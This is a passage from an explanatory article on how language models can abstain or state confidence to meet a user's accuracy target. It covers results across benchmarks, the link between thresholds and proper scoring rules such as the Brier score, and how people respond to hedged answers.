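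When the target rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight tests, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%. Models trained by earlier methods barely changed. The target did control the smaller model's behavior, but a user who asked for 90% accuracy would still have scored worse than if the model had answered nothing. The model answered 51% of questions and got 81% of those right, which at c = 9 gives a score of about −0.46 points per question.

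The larger model did better, and its accuracy on the pooled test questions fell short of the target by an average of 0.1 percentage points.

Kumaran and colleagues found that a threshold control can also have the wrong scale. In their tests, a 1-point rise in Gemma's confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the stated threshold. Raising the threshold by 10 points therefore had about the same effect as requiring 15 more points of confidence. A developer could measure this and correct for it, but a user would have no way of knowing the scale was off.

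### One setting, different topics

The larger Qwen3 model did well overall, but its results varied widely between subjects. In the table, the shortfall is how far accuracy fell below the target, averaged over ten targets from 0% to 90%. The score uses the 1 − t, 0, −t scale, on which always abstaining earns 0.

| Test | Accuracy with abstaining disabled | Average shortfall, percentage points | Average score |
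|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 94.8% | 0 | +0.50 |
| MMLU-Pro, broad academic exam | 76.7% | 0.2 | +0.34 |
| GPQA, graduate science | 47.1% | 7.2 | +0.11 |
| AIME, competition maths | 27.3% | 0 | +0.09 |
| AA-Omniscience, factual knowledge | 20.0% | 20.9 | −0.02 |
| SimpleQA Verified, short facts | 8.3% | 36.8 | −0.13 |

On SimpleQA Verified, the shortfall implies that only about 9% of the model's answers were right, averaged over targets from 10% to 90%. The model abstained often, which kept its score well above the −0.37 it would have got by answering every question, but the answers it gave were little more likely to be right than the ones it withheld.

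Difficulty alone doesn't explain this, because the model met its targets on AIME, where it could solve only about a quarter of the problems. Half of its training questions were mathematical, which may have helped. He and colleagues also suggest that errors on SimpleQA more often come from missing knowledge, which leaves the model less room to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Whatever the cause, someone who found the 90% setting reliable on maths problems would be badly misled if they trusted it on obscure facts.

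Even a system that followed the threshold perfectly would not serve every topic or language equally. Suppose its confidence is spread evenly from 50% to 100% on questions in English and from 0% to 90% on the same questions in another language. At a threshold of 80%, it would answer 40% of the questions in English and 11% in the other language.

How much of a language a model has learned can affect its calibration as well as its coverage. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", while a model that has learned some has to estimate its confidence. The example is only illustrative, but it suggests that models should be calibrated and tested separately in languages they have only partly learned.

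Lowering the threshold for the second language would even out coverage only by giving its speakers less reliable answers. If an error harms them just as much, they would be worse off. A lower threshold makes sense only if going without an answer is worse for them, perhaps because they have fewer other sources. Otherwise, better training data or a search tool in that language would help more.

### Stating a confidence and letting the user decide

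A system could also answer every question, state its confidence, and let the user decide whether to accept the answer. The quiz player would accept answers with confidence above 50%, and the pharmacist those above 90%. If the stated confidence is accurate and both users keep to these thresholds, they get their best possible scores of 0.25 and 0.05, and the system needs no information about either of them.

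#### An average over every threshold

Grading such a system on the scores of all its possible users leads to a standard measure of forecasts. Suppose the system states a confidence s, and each user accepts the answer if s is above their own threshold t. A user scores 1 − t for accepting a right answer, −t for accepting a wrong one, and 0 for rejecting an answer.

If users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, only those between 0 and s accept. The average score over all users is then

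∫₀ˢ (1 − t) dt = s − s²/2 for a right answer, and

∫₀ˢ (−t) dt = −s²/2 for a wrong one.

Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Both results fit a single formula:

average score = y/2 − (s − y)²/2.

The squared term is the Brier score, which measures how far a stated probability was from what happened. The formula is therefore half a point for being right, minus half the Brier score. An answer with 70% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.3²/2 = 0.455 if right and −0.7²/2 = −0.245 if wrong. Doubling the formula gives the reward that Wu and colleagues used to train a model's confidence.

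The connection between confidence thresholds and scoring rules is much older than language models. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, trace it to work from 1966 and to a 1989 paper by Mark Schervish. For each threshold t, they define a loss of t for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t for rejecting a right one. A scoring rule is proper if reporting your true confidence gives the best expected score. Under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of these losses, and equal weights give the Brier score.

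Weighting the thresholds differently gives a different scoring rule. The logarithmic score, another common measure, weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that this makes mistakes at thresholds near 0 or 1 matter more, which can change how methods rank. For medical predictions, *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes choosing uneven weights when some thresholds are known to matter more.

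*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) turns this into a general method for designing training rewards. It uses the penalty scale, on which equal weights give a reward of s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one. Like the formula above, this reward is highest on average when the stated confidence is accurate, but it penalizes extreme overconfidence far more. A wrong answer with 99% confidence loses 3.6 points instead of 0.49.

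Stating accurate confidence is the best policy whichever users count most, so it avoids much of the problem of comparing different people's gains. The problem returns only when choosing between two models whose stated confidence is imperfect, since one may be better for careful users and the other for quiz players. Ehm and colleagues suggest plotting both models' losses at every threshold. If one model has lower losses at every threshold, it is better however the users are weighted.

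Stated confidence hasn't clearly outperformed a threshold in the prompt. He and colleagues compared their models, which were prompted with a threshold, with models trained to state their confidence, whose answers they then filtered at each target. On the pooled questions, stated confidence scored higher with the smaller model (0.235 against 0.214) but lower with the larger one (0.236 against 0.261). The models that stated confidence also gave it to only one decimal place, so users at 81% and 89% would have accepted the same answers. This matters little for most users, because small mismatches in the threshold do little harm.

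#### How people use stated confidence

The main weakness of this approach is that people may not use the stated confidence as intended. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, asked 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers included a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still relied too much on wrong answers. Less personal wording, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

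The experiment shows that hedging can help, but not that people can compare a percentage with their own threshold. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI's models should express doubt in everyday language and avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them. Phrases such as "I think" are natural in conversation, but the pharmacist can't tell whether such a phrase means 60% or 95% confidence.

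Ignoring the stated confidence can be very harmful. The pharmacist in the earlier example would average −4 points per question if they accepted every answer, and they gain only 0.05 points per question by using the confidence correctly. Ignoring it on more than about one question in 80 would therefore leave them worse off than having no answers.

A system can limit this risk by withholding its least certain answers and stating its confidence in the rest. If it withheld answers below 50% confidence, a pharmacist who ignored the stated confidence would average −0.75 instead of −4, and one who used it would still average 0.05. The quiz player's average would stay at 0.25. Raising the minimum to 80% would let the pharmacist ignore the stated confidence without losing points on average, but it would lower the quiz player's average to 0.16.
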